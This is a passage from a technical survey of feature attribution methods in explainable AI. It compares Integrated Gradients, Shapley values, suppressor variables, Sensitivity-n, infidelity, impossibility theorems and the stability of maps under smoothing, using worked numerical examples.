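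### A reversed ranking that passes

A map can satisfy all three rules and still be badly wrong. For f = 10·x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the contributions are (10, 1). The map (1, 10) has no zeros, and its scores add up to 11, as completeness requires. But it ranks the features in the wrong order, and each score is off by a factor of ten. The map is also wrong as a measure of slopes or removal effects, since both are (10, 1).

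It is easy to build a method that makes this mistake all the time, so the objection holds even though the rules are meant for methods rather than single maps. The method computes the Integrated Gradients map, then moves each non-zero score to the next feature with a non-zero score, and the last score to the first such feature.

1. If only one feature has moved, it has the only non-zero score, which stays where it is. The method satisfies the feature-sensitivity axiom.
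2. Dummy features have scores of zero and keep them.
3. The total doesn't change, so the method satisfies completeness.

The method passes on every function that Integrated Gradients can handle, but when two or more features contribute, it nearly always assigns the scores to the wrong ones. Ruling it out requires stronger conditions, such as Sensitivity-n or the set of rules that only Shapley values satisfy.

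*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that completeness lets a reader interpret each score as a share of the change in the output. Completeness is necessary for that reading, but it constrains only the total, and a complete map that also ranks the features correctly can still give the wrong shares. Wang and colleagues use the model 2·x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), where the correct order puts x₁ first. The map (2.9, 0.1) ranks x₁ first and adds up to the correct total of 3, but it makes x₁ look 29 times as important as x₂ when it is only twice as important.

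Sarpong and Commey write that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. This fits the dispute over the flat slope, but not (1, 10), which is wrong even though it satisfies the axioms.

### Features that only cancel noise

So far, a correct map has meant one that correctly describes the model. Some researchers think this is the wrong standard. Their main evidence is suppressor variables, which are features that are unrelated to what the model predicts but help it by cancelling noise in another feature.

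Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. In their simplified model, the measured blood glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise,

where C is the amount of carbohydrate eaten, Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes, and what they eat has nothing to do with it. Suppose the test shows 130. If the patient ate 100 units of carbohydrate, the breakfast explains the reading, and the probability of diabetes is about 0.04%. If the patient ate 10 units, it is about 99.9%. A good model has to use C, and Shapley values give a large breakfast a negative score. A careless reader could conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

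Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that maps should not score such features. They propose the statistical association property, which allows a feature a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the target, which is what the model is trained to predict. They consider this property necessary but not sufficient for the usual purposes of explanation, including finding faults in a model and making scientific discoveries.

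A small example adapted from Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, shows what is at stake. The target z is 1 or −1. Feature x₁ is z plus some noise, and feature x₂ is the noise alone, so the model x₁ − x₂ recovers z exactly. Let the noise also be 1 or −1, with equal probability. If z = 1 and the noise is −1, the input is (0, −1) and the output is 1. Four methods give four different maps:

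| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Observational Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the suppressor, x₂, because x₁ happens to equal its baseline value. Pattern scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output over the whole dataset. The output is always z, which varies with x₁ but not with x₂, so Pattern gives x₂ a score of zero.

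The feature-sensitivity axiom requires a non-zero score for x₂ here, since only x₂ differs from the baseline and the output changes from 0 to 1. The statistical association property requires a score of zero, so no method can satisfy both. Pattern also violates the dummy axiom, because it would give a score of 1 to an unused copy of x₁. Haufe and colleagues describe Sundararajan and colleagues' axioms as meaningful sanity checks that do not define correctness. But if Haufe and colleagues are right about the association property, a good method sometimes has to fail one of those checks.

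Their practical examples are persuasive. Suppose a hiring model puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. It might be discriminating, or it might be subtracting the influence of sex from another feature so that its output no longer depends on sex. An attribution map can look the same in both cases. *Feature salience* (2026) makes a similar point about watermarks in photographs. A map may highlight a watermark because the network has learned a shortcut, or only because the network is removing the watermark from the pixels beneath it. In the study, networks trained on balanced data did equally well on images with and without the watermark.

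The reply is that these maps describe the model correctly and that the mistake is to read them as statements about the world. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) distinguishes the true features of an object from the numbers entered into the model. If the noise changes in the world, x₁ and x₂ change together and the output stays the same, but if someone changes only the number entered for x₂, the output changes. Integrated Gradients describes the model correctly, because when x₁ is 0, the model could not have computed the answer without x₂.

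Chen and colleagues describe this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data. They compare two versions of Shapley values that differ in how they fill in missing features. The interventional version fills them in without regard to the known features, and it satisfies the dummy axiom. The observational version uses values that are likely given the known features, so it can give credit to a feature the model never uses. For example, in a linear model that predicted death within five years from health survey data, body mass index received a score although it was not an input, because it is correlated with features that were.

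They compared the two versions on two tasks.

- For a model of loan defaults, they reset each applicant's top-ranked features to the average, one by one, up to ten. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster.
- For a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, they used each version to rank the genes in a sparse linear model. The observational ranking found more of the 40.

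The loan result was nearly guaranteed because, by the paper's own formula, the interventional scores measure the effect of resetting a feature to its average. The gene result is more informative, but the advantage depended on the model. When the researchers switched to a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, the interventional scores also benefited from that spreading.

Being true to the data in this sense does not satisfy Haufe and colleagues either. In the example with noise, neither x₂ alone nor x₁ = 0 alone gives any information about z, but together they determine it. Observational Shapley values therefore give the suppressor half the credit. Martin and Haufe trace this to collider bias, in which two unrelated causes of the same measurement become associated once the measurement is known. Their method, cc-Shapley, measures how much a feature reveals about the target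 when the other features have been set by intervention. Artificially setting a patient's glucose breaks its link to both breakfast and diabetes, so carbohydrates get a score of zero. Unlike a map of the model alone, the method needs a causal diagram of where the data came from.

The association property also wrongly excludes features that are informative only in combination. Suppose the target is 1 if exactly one of two fair coins shows heads. Neither coin alone is associated with the target, so under the property both must score zero, even though a perfect model uses both coins and nothing else. Martin and Haufe recognise that looking at one feature at a time can miss such combinations. Their example, the product of two coin flips coded as 0 and 1, doesn't show this, because seeing a 1 on one coin raises the expected product from 1/4 to 1/2. In the exactly-one-head case, cc-Shapley gives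 both coins non-zero scores, which violates the association property. A causal definition doesn't automatically help. *Null importance* (2026) counts a feature as causally irrelevant if setting it to different values never changes the distribution of the outcome. This definition correctly classes breakfast as irrelevant, but it also classes each coin as irrelevant.

Removal tests can't settle the dispute, because they also depend on what the model does with its inputs. Wilming and colleagues derive the best linear classifier when the noise in the two features is correlated but not identical. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, their formulas give weights of 0.70 for the informative feature and −0.71 for the suppressor. Setting the suppressor's weight to zero raises the mean squared error by 0.25, so a map does better on a removal test if it assigns importance to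 the suppressor. Haufe and colleagues see this as a flaw that removal tests share with attribution methods. The result is correct for anyone who wants to know what the model computes, since the model gets worse without the suppressor.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether faithfulness is enough. Haufe and colleagues say it is insufficient for the purposes they list, and the hiring example supports them. An auditor who finds a high score for sex learns that the model's function responds to that input. To find out whether the model discriminates, the auditor also needs to know how sex is related to the other features and to the outcome, which no description of the function contains.

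## Sensitivity conditions strong enough to fix the map

Completeness lets through a reversed ranking because it constrains only the total of the scores. A stronger condition would also constrain the sum for every smaller group of features. Ancona and colleagues propose such a condition, which they call Sensitivity-n. For every set S of n features, it requires

Σ Aᵢ (over the features in S) = F(x) − F(x with the features in S set to the baseline).

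If the model has N features, Sensitivity-N is completeness. Sensitivity-1 requires each score to equal the effect of removing that feature alone, so occlusion satisfies it by construction.

### When Sensitivity-n can hold

Completeness is the only one of these conditions that leaves a choice of map. For any n below N, at most one map can satisfy Sensitivity-n. With three features and n = 2, for example, the sums for the three pairs determine each score:

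A₁ = ½ · [(A₁ + A₂) + (A₁ + A₃) − (A₂ + A₃)]

A map that satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n correctly predicts the output after any removal. It is therefore faithful to how the model responds to removals, so this condition is one of the few sensitivity conditions sufficient for a kind of faithfulness.

Different values of n can require different maps. For F = x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), setting either feature to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so Sensitivity-1 requires the map (1, 1). Setting both to 0 also lowers the output by 1, so Sensitivity-2 requires scores that add up to 1, and no map can satisfy both conditions. For x₁·x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1), setting any one, two or three features to 0 lowers the output by 1. Sensitivity-1 then requires a score of 1 for each feature, and Sensitivity-2 requires 1/2. Sensitivity-3 requires a total of 1, or 1/3 each if the features share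 it equally.

Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they study all satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear. They explain that one score per feature leaves too few degrees of freedom to capture interactions, since N features can be removed in 2^N − 1 different combinations but have only N scores.

However, a model doesn't have to be linear for a single map to satisfy both conditions, as long as the effects of removing its features add up. The proof assumes that any non-linear model has two features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, but x₁² + x₂² has no such pair. At the input (1, 1), removing either feature lowers the output by 1 and removing both lowers it by 2, so the map (1, 1) satisfies both conditions. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients both produce this map, while gradient times input gives (2, 2) and fails.

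Even a map that meets every condition describes only the effect of removing features completely. The one-feature model F(x) = sin(2πx) outputs 0 at both the input x = 1 and the baseline x = 0. A score of 0 therefore satisfies Sensitivity-n for n = 1, the only possible value, although the output reaches both 1 and −1 between the baseline and the input.

Ancona and colleagues measured how closely each condition holds in large networks. They drew 100 random sets of n features from each input and computed the correlation between the sum of each set's scores and the fall in the output when those features were removed. They averaged this correlation over a thousand inputs per dataset, with n ranging from 1 to about 80% of the features. In all their experiments, the correlation for occlusion fell steadily as n grew.

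A perfect correlation at every n doesn't guarantee that the scores are right. Adding 100 to every score, including the scores of features the model doesn't use, raises every sum of n scores by the same amount and leaves the correlation unchanged.

### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replace the correlation with a squared error and allow changes other than removal. If I is a random change to the input, the infidelity of a map A is

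E[(I·A − (F(x) − F(x − I)))²].

Here I·A is the sum of each feature's change times its score. This is the output change that the map predicts, and F(x) − F(x − I) is the actual change. The scores are rates per unit of change, but every removal in the product example changes a feature by exactly 1, so a feature's score is also the predicted output change from removing it.

Suppose a tester weights the three possible removals in that example equally. Each error below is the predicted fall in the output minus the actual fall.

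| Map | x₁ removed | x₂ removed | Both removed | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Shapley (1/2, 1/2) | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Best possible (2/3, 2/3) | −1/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 |

The best map comes from an ordinary least-squares fit. Yeh and colleagues derive a general formula, which one can write as

A = (E[I·Iᵀ])⁻¹ · E[I·(F(x) − F(x − I))].

The best map depends on the weights. If the tester removes both features with probability p, and each feature alone with probability (1 − p)/2, the best score for each feature is (1 + p)/(1 + 3p). This score is 1 when p = 0, 2/3 when p = 1/3, and close to 1/2 when p is close to 1. So for the same function, input and baseline, every score above 1/2 and up to 1 is best for some choice of weights.

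Yeh and colleagues show that several familiar methods minimize infidelity for particular perturbations. When a method's scores are amounts, they equal the best rates multiplied by the distance from the baseline.

| Perturbation | Map with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| All features move to the baseline together | Any complete map |
| One feature moves by a vanishingly small amount | Gradient |
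| One feature moves to the baseline | Occlusion |
| Random sets of features move to the baseline, with a particular set of weights | Shapley values |

The weights for Shapley values become infinite when every feature is removed, so the map must satisfy completeness exactly. This matches the product example, where the best score approaches 1/2 as p approaches 1.

A map with zero infidelity predicts the output correctly for essentially every perturbation in the test, so it is faithful to those perturbations. This is little evidence that it is faithful to others. Yeh and colleagues argue, for instance, that removing scattered pixels from a photograph may be almost meaningless because the surrounding pixels still carry most of the information, so they propose removing whole squares instead. That is sensible for photographs, but it changes what the scores mean.

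Infidelity above zero doesn't necessarily count against the method, since in the product example with equal weights, every map has an infidelity of at least 1/9. A tester who knows the lowest possible value can separate the method's own error from the error that any list of scores would have.

### The rules that single out Shapley values

Another way to fix the map is to add axioms until only one map satisfies them. Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy the dummy axiom, completeness and two further rules:

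- Symmetry: two features get the same score if adding either one to any set of the other features changes the output by the same amount.
- Linearity: if a model is the sum of two models, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for those two models.

The rules apply to a table, v(S), which lists the model's output when only the features in S are present. They allow only one map. The table can be split into pieces, one for each group of features, where a piece contributes only when its whole group is present. For each piece, the dummy axiom gives zero to features outside the group, and symmetry and completeness divide the contribution equally among the features inside it. Linearity then adds up the attributions from all the pieces.

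For F = 10·x₁ + x₂ + 6·x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), x₁ alone contributes 10, x₂ alone contributes 1, and their product contributes 6. Each feature gets half of the 6, so the map is (13, 4). Without the product term, the map is (10, 1), so these rules exclude the reversed map (1, 10) that satisfied the weaker axioms.

Different functions can have the same Shapley map, so a unique map doesn't fully describe the function. The product x₁·x₂ has a single piece of 1 for the pair, which gives the map (1/2, 1/2). The map for max(x₁, x₂) is also (1/2, 1/2), although its pieces are 1 for each feature and −1 for the pair. Removing one feature reduces the product to zero but leaves the maximum unchanged, and the maps don't show this difference.

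The theorem also covers only methods that work from v(S). Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and its own version of symmetry, but in the min(x₁, x₂) example from Sundararajan and colleagues, it gives all the credit to x₁ while Shapley values split it equally. The two methods can differ because Integrated Gradients uses the function's slopes between the baseline and the input, and v(S) does not contain those slopes.

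Finally, v(S) depends on how one removes a feature. Sarpong and Commey say this choice is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution modelling. Suppose the model is F = x₁ and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. Their shared value is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the input is (1, 1).

| Rule for removing features | Shapley map |
|---|---|
| Set them to a baseline of 0 | (1, 0) |
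| Average over the data, ignoring the known features (interventional) | (1/2, 0) |
| Average over the data, given the known features (observational) | (1/4, 1/4) |

Under the observational rule, knowing x₂ reveals x₁, so x₂ changes the expected output and is not a dummy. Each map is the only one that satisfies the four axioms for its own v(S). We therefore can't use the axioms to determine which map is right without first deciding what it means for a feature to be absent.

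### Counterexamples from logic

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, reject even exactly computed Shapley values. Their standard comes from logic. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values alone guarantee the prediction, and from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

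One of their examples has three features, each 0 or 1. The model returns x₂ if x₁ = 1 and x₃ if x₁ = 0. At (1, 0, 1), it returns 0. The values x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 guarantee this result and form the only abductive explanation, so x₃ is irrelevant. But if removing a feature means averaging over both of its values, the Shapley map is (−1/4, −3/8, 1/8), which gives x₃ a non-zero score.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of Boolean features from three upwards, there are functions in which an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score and functions in which a relevant feature scores zero. From four features upwards, both can happen in the same function. To answer the criticism that these examples were all Boolean, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, found similar cases with features that take more values and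 with more than two classes. They also prove that a minimal set of changes that alters a prediction never includes an irrelevant feature. In the example, changing x₁ or x₂ alone flips the output, but changing x₃ alone does not.

Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the defence that Shapley values measure something other than logical relevance, and respond that an irrelevant feature ought to have no importance. But their definition of relevance counts only features that help to secure the prediction, and a feature can also push against it. Suppose three people vote on a motion, which fails by two votes to one. The two votes against are enough to defeat it, so the vote in favour is irrelevant in the logical sense. With the same averaging rule, the Shapley map is (−1/3, −1/3, 1/6), and the positive score correctly reflects the third vote's push towards passing.

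Similarly, because x₃ = 1 in the example, changing x₁ to 0 would change the output to 1. If x₃ were 0, changing x₁ would have no effect. The score of 1/8 reflects a real property of the function, but it would mislead a reader who took it as a reason for this prediction.

A zero score for a relevant feature is a more serious problem. A relevant feature completes some set of features that guarantees the prediction, so adding it to the rest of that set must change the average output. Its Shapley value can be zero only if it makes contributions of the opposite sign when it is added to other sets, and these cancel that change. A zero score therefore doesn't mean that the feature has no influence.

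Changing the removal rule does not reliably help. With a baseline of (1, 1, 1), the map for the three-feature example becomes (0, −1, 0). The irrelevant x₃ now scores zero, but so does x₁, which is relevant. Huang and Marques-Silva propose a different measure that gives zero to exactly the irrelevant features. Computing it requires listing every abductive explanation, which they concede will be difficult for complex models.

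They also compared exact Shapley values with the output of the SHAP program and reported that the two rankings almost never matched. A user who trusts the uniqueness theorem may therefore be looking at scores it doesn't apply to.

### Very small changes

As the perturbations shrink to zero, requiring low infidelity forces the map to be the gradient. Potyka and colleagues' theorem that only the gradient is locally quantitatively faithful rests on the same idea. For the product of two features at (1, 1), the gradient map (1, 1) predicts the output after changes h₁ and h₂ with an error of h₁·h₂. The error is 0.0001 if both features rise by 0.01, but 1 if both fall to zero.

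Potyka and colleagues also define a weaker condition that concerns only the signs of the scores. If a score is positive, the output must rise when the feature increases slightly and fall when it decreases slightly. If the score is negative, the reverse must hold. They prove that the gradient meets this condition for every differentiable classifier, and that no map meeting it can give a feature a score with the opposite sign to the gradient's.

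The condition does not restrict scores of zero, so an all-zero map also satisfies it. Potyka and colleagues therefore add a stronger version, in which a score can be zero only if the classifier's output does not depend on that feature near the input. No map can satisfy this version at a turning point, such as x = 0 for their classifier φ(x²).

They claim that the gradient satisfies the stronger version when the classifier is strictly increasing or decreasing in each feature. But φ(x³) is a counterexample, because it is strictly increasing and its slope at x = 0 is zero.

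The theorems assume a differentiable classifier and continuous features. Differentiability is a mild assumption, because a ReLU network has a gradient everywhere except at the boundaries between its linear regions. Requiring continuous features excludes words and, strictly speaking, pixels with whole-number values. Potyka and colleagues blame such discrete data for the noisy gradients that other researchers have seen in images and text.

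A more basic limitation is that "slightly" can mean an arbitrarily small distance. In the earlier example of a rising function with tiny zigzags, the gradient at some points is −4, which meets both the quantitative and sign conditions. But it is accurate only up to the next corner of the zigzag, and increasing the feature by a noticeable amount raises the output. The gradient is the only faithful map for infinitesimal changes, but how far from the input it stays accurate depends on the model.

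### What complete scores cannot reveal

A gradient map isn't complete, meaning it doesn't add up to the output, and no complete map can stay fixed as a gradient map does. Srinivas and Fleuret proved a version of this conflict in 2019. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) summarizes their result as showing that no complete method can be weakly dependent on the input. A map is weakly dependent on the input if, for a piecewise linear model, it depends only on the weights.

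The investment example shows why. Putting another $1,000 into x₁ leaves the weights unchanged but raises the output by $1,050, so the scores of a complete map must rise by $1,050 in total. Gradient times input is complete and is also correct for this model, so weak dependence, like completeness, is not necessary for every kind of faithfulness.

Bilodeau and colleagues ask what a user can infer from complete scores about the model's behaviour near an input. As a practical example, they cite a study of clinical trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patient survival.

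Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. By linear they mean that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both qualify. The user sees the scores and has to decide between two descriptions of what happens when one feature moves by up to δ, for example that the output rises or that it falls. The theorem concerns two rates, each taken for the model on which the user's rule does worst:

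- the probability of accepting the first description when it is true
- the probability of accepting the second description when it is true

These two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, which a coin flip already achieves.

The theorem's first main assumption is that the baseline has some weight outside the range of small changes, as a black image usually does. The second is that the class of possible models can combine either behaviour near the input with linear pieces elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues note that moderately sized ReLU networks satisfy the second assumption.

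The proof builds two models that differ in exactly the way the user wants to test but get the same score. A pair with one feature, an input of 1 and a baseline of 0 is enough to show the idea:

- Model A returns x, so the output rises everywhere.
- Model B rises from 0 to 1.2 as x goes from 0 to 0.8, and then falls by 1 for each unit of x.

Both models return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both. But near the input, a small increase in x raises model A's output and lowers model B's. The gradient distinguishes the two models because it is 1 for A and −1 for B.

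The score of 1 is not an error, because in both models moving x from the baseline to the input raised the output by 1. The theorem therefore rules out an inference from the scores but leaves open whether they correctly describe contributions. Sarpong and Commey summarize the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata, but Integrated Gradients satisfies both properties in the theorem.

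A worst-case result may also be a poor guide to typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore study functions of the form a·xⁿ − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution. They report that at x = 1, a complete and linear score has the opposite sign to the slope 25% to 50% of the time. They require the average of xⁿ over the baseline data to lie between 1/2 and 1, but the bound also needs a condition on the average of x that the main statement omits. For n = 2, the signs differ about 30% of the time when x² averages 0.6 and x averages zero, but only about 2% of the time with a single baseline of 0.8, which also meets the stated condition.

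### Experiments with real data

Bilodeau and colleagues tested the same inferences on five tabular datasets, including credit approval and wine origin, and on three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and explained 20 test examples per network. They used the scores to predict whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output more, and whether the output was unusually responsive to that feature. To check these predictions, they moved that feature alone by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output at 20 points.

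SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks. On images, all methods were close to guessing, so avoiding completeness was not enough to solve the problem.

The question about direction was partly unfair to methods that report amounts. The researchers took a high score to mean that increasing the feature would raise the output. But in a linear model, if the baseline is the average, such scores have the opposite sign to the weight whenever the feature is below average. If that happens half the time, the test would be no better than guessing, even for a model this simple. Dividing the score by the feature's distance from the baseline would recover the weight. The sign flip may help explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with a baseline at each feature's minimum, where the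 distance is never negative.

The image results are harder to explain this way, because the gradient has no such sign problem and also did badly. Bilodeau and colleagues also defend their reading of the scores by citing published work that reads them the same way. Their experiments are therefore good evidence against this common practice, but weaker evidence that the scores contain no usable information.

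### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose, as a remedy, defining the task precisely and then running the model many times. For example, to find out whether the output responds to a watermark, a tester can change the watermark's pixels at random and see whether the output changes by more than a set amount.

They prove that such a test never raises a false alarm. Its chance of detecting a real response depends on how fast the output can change. If it can change by at most L per unit of a feature, and the tester is looking for a change of ε within a distance δ, then n runs detect it with probability

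1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ.

For L = 1, an output change of 0.01 and a distance of 0.05, each run succeeds with probability 0.4, so five runs give a 92% chance of detection. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for ten pixels, and by the same scaling, 20 pixels would need about 200 million. They acknowledge that the test can be inefficient and that more efficient tests still lack guarantees for specific tasks.

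Attributions can also score groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a positive result for grouped attribution and its own impossibility result for ordinary attribution. The impossibility result uses very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, whereas the paper says Bilodeau and colleagues assume complex functions made of many linear pieces. This contrast is overstated, since model B above has one feature and two pieces.

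Scoring groups of features solves the product example. A single score of 1 for the pair, counted only while both features are present, correctly predicts the effect of removing either feature or both. The maximum needs three scores, one for each feature and one for the pair. In general, a model with N features may need 2^N − 1 scores to predict every removal exactly, so this approach is practical only when most of those scores are zero or small enough to ignore.

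## How much a map should change when the input changes

Sensitivity-n and infidelity evaluate a map at one input, while stability describes how much the map changes when the input changes slightly. If two photographs differ only by invisible noise and a network gives both the same label, most people would distrust a method that produced very different maps for the two. Researchers therefore usually treat a large change in the map as a fault.

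### Max-sensitivity

The usual measure comes from Yeh and colleagues. For a map A(x) and a small radius r, max-sensitivity is

max ‖A(y) − A(x)‖ over all inputs y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r.

Lower sensitivity is better. Yeh and colleagues estimate it as the largest change in the map across 50 random inputs within the radius, so they can miss the input that changes the map most and report too low a value. They first rescale every map to length 1, so the measure ignores changes in the overall size of the scores and can't exceed 2.

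Stability is not sufficient for faithfulness. A method that gives every feature a score of 1 on every input has a max-sensitivity of zero, the best possible value. Yeh and colleagues point this out and call such an explanation "vacuous". A fixed map can also be misleading. For the investment model, a method that always returned (10, 1.05) would get a perfect score even though it swaps the two rates.

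A map can be faithful without having low sensitivity. The function f(x) = |x| has a slope of −1 below zero and 1 above it. At x = 0.01, with a radius of 0.1, the gradient map has a max-sensitivity of 2, although every slope is exact. With a smaller radius, this still happens for inputs close enough to zero. Some researchers instead divide the change in the map by the change in the input, but that ratio grows without limit as the two inputs approach zero from opposite sides. Yeh and colleagues chose max-sensitivity partly because it stays finite in such cases.

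The bound from weight randomization also applies here, where D is now the distance between the correct maps at two inputs. For example, the slope of |x| is −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so D is 2, and a map that hardly changes between the two sides must be wrong on at least one of them.

How much a map should change depends on what it measures. For the function |x|, the gradient jumps from −1 to 1 as x crosses 0, but x's contribution relative to a baseline of 0 is |x|, which changes without a jump. Contributions can also jump. For min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients returns (1, 0) at the input (1, 1.01) and (0, 1) at (1.01, 1). The output is 1 in both cases, and the Shapley values stay at (1/2, 1/2).

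Distance may also be the wrong way to compare maps. *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, by Chen, Guo and colleagues, argues that distance diverges from human perception and measures the stability of the top-scoring features instead. Going from (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) to (0.49, 0.50, 0.01) replaces the top feature, while going from (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), a change about 26 times as large in distance, does not. Their measure may be closer to what users notice, but a map that never changes still passes, and the correct slopes of min(x₁, x₂) still fail near x₁ = x₂.

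Some researchers nevertheless see stability as a route to faithfulness. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help uncover faithful ones, citing work on text by Yin and colleagues, though it concedes that the result could depend on how one measures faithfulness. A theorem by Yeh and colleagues supports a limited version of this claim. Let P be the largest average change in the map's predictions of the effects of perturbations when the input moves by up to r. Let B and B′ be the largest changes in the function itself, near the input and near the perturbed input. If P is larger than B + B′, then at some input within r the infidelity is at least

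((P − B − B′)/2)².

Suppose the function is |x|, the input is 0.01, r is 0.02 and the perturbation lowers x by 0.1. The gradient predicts that the output will fall by 0.1 if x is above zero and rise by 0.1 if x is below it, so P is 0.2. B and B′ are both 0.02, so the infidelity must reach at least 0.0064 somewhere nearby. At x = 0.01 it is 0.0324, because the gradient predicts a fall of 0.1 but the output rises by 0.08. A map that changes much more than the function does is therefore wrong about steps of that size, though it can still give the correct slopes.

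### Smoothing

SmoothGrad makes gradient maps more stable by averaging them over noisy copies of the input. Yeh and colleagues prove that when maps from any attribution method are averaged this way, the max-sensitivity of the averaged map is no higher than the average max-sensitivity of the original maps nearby. For |x|, averaging the slope over all points within 0.5 of the input gives x/0.5 near zero. Without rescaling, the max-sensitivity at 0.01 falls from 2 to 0.2.

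Averaging can also make a map more faithful. Yeh and colleagues give a function of two features, a and b, whose gradient keeps switching between (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the gap between a and b changes. At (20, 11.9) the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), which gives b no importance, even though raising b to 15.9 raises the output to 18. Averaging the gradient over a very wide area gives about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts the rise of 2.

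Whether infidelity is certain to fall depends on two quantities:

- C₁ is small if the function responds to perturbations in much the same way at all the nearby inputs, compared with how badly the nearby maps predict its response at the original input.
- C₂ is close to 0 if the errors of the nearby maps cancel when averaged, and 1 if they are all the same.

Yeh and colleagues prove that the infidelity of the averaged map is at most C₂/(1 − 2√C₁) times the average infidelity of the original maps at nearby inputs. They state this for C₁ up to 1/√2 (about 0.71), but the denominator is positive only if C₁ is below 1/4. Even then, the theorem guarantees that the averaged map has lower infidelity than the nearby average only if C₂ is less than 1 − 2√C₁, which is 0.6 when C₁ is 0.04.

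When these conditions don't hold, averaging can make an explanation less faithful. At x = 0.2, the slope of |x| is 1, which correctly predicts that lowering x by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.1. Averaging the slope over all points within 0.5 reduces it to 0.4, which predicts a fall of only 0.04. The theorem doesn't apply here because C₁ is greater than 1.

Yeh and colleagues tested smoothing by averaging each map over 200 noisy copies of the image, and reported means over 50 images per dataset. The MNIST rows below are for maps of rates, and the other rows are for maps of amounts.

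| Images and method | Max-sensitivity, before and after | Infidelity, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.86, 0.23 | 4.12, 1.84 |
| MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 0.77, 0.22 | 2.75, 1.52 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 1.15, 1.15 | 15.99, 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 1.08, 0.90 | 16.03, 15.90 |
| ImageNet, gradient | 1.16, 0.59 | 0.25, 0.24 |
| ImageNet, guided backpropagation | 1.09, 0.41 | 0.15, 0.15 |

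They conclude that smoothing improved both measures for every method and dataset, but this slightly overstates the results because two of the comparisons were ties. On ImageNet, smoothing made the maps much more stable but barely changed their infidelity. The map designed to minimize infidelity on ImageNet had by far the lowest infidelity, 0.04, but it was also the least stable, with the highest max-sensitivity, 1.33.

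The amount of smoothing also affects both measures. When Yeh and colleagues increased the averaging radius on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0, max-sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose.

In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) prove that the robustness of explanations depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model gives robust explanations without smoothing. For other models, smoothing makes explanations strictly more robust but may make them less faithful. They prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad and report supporting experiments with six explanation methods and four network architectures.

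Yeh and colleagues, by contrast, say that there need not be a trade-off between stability and faithfulness. The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because a little smoothing can improve both measures even if more smoothing improves stability but reduces faithfulness. The effect of smoothing also depends on how faithfulness is defined. The gradient is already exact as a map of slopes, so averaging can't make it more faithful and may make it less so. Averaging can help only if the map is meant to predict the effects of larger changes to the input.

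*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) found a similar pattern with a different stabilizing procedure, MeTFA. MeTFA slightly lowered the faithfulness of some methods on traditional measures and greatly raised it on new measures designed to be robust. The paper suggests that the original maps had overfitted to fragile features or artifacts. But if the model itself relies on fragile features, a faithful map has to include them, and removing them would hide a fault in the model.

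### When the whole input shifts

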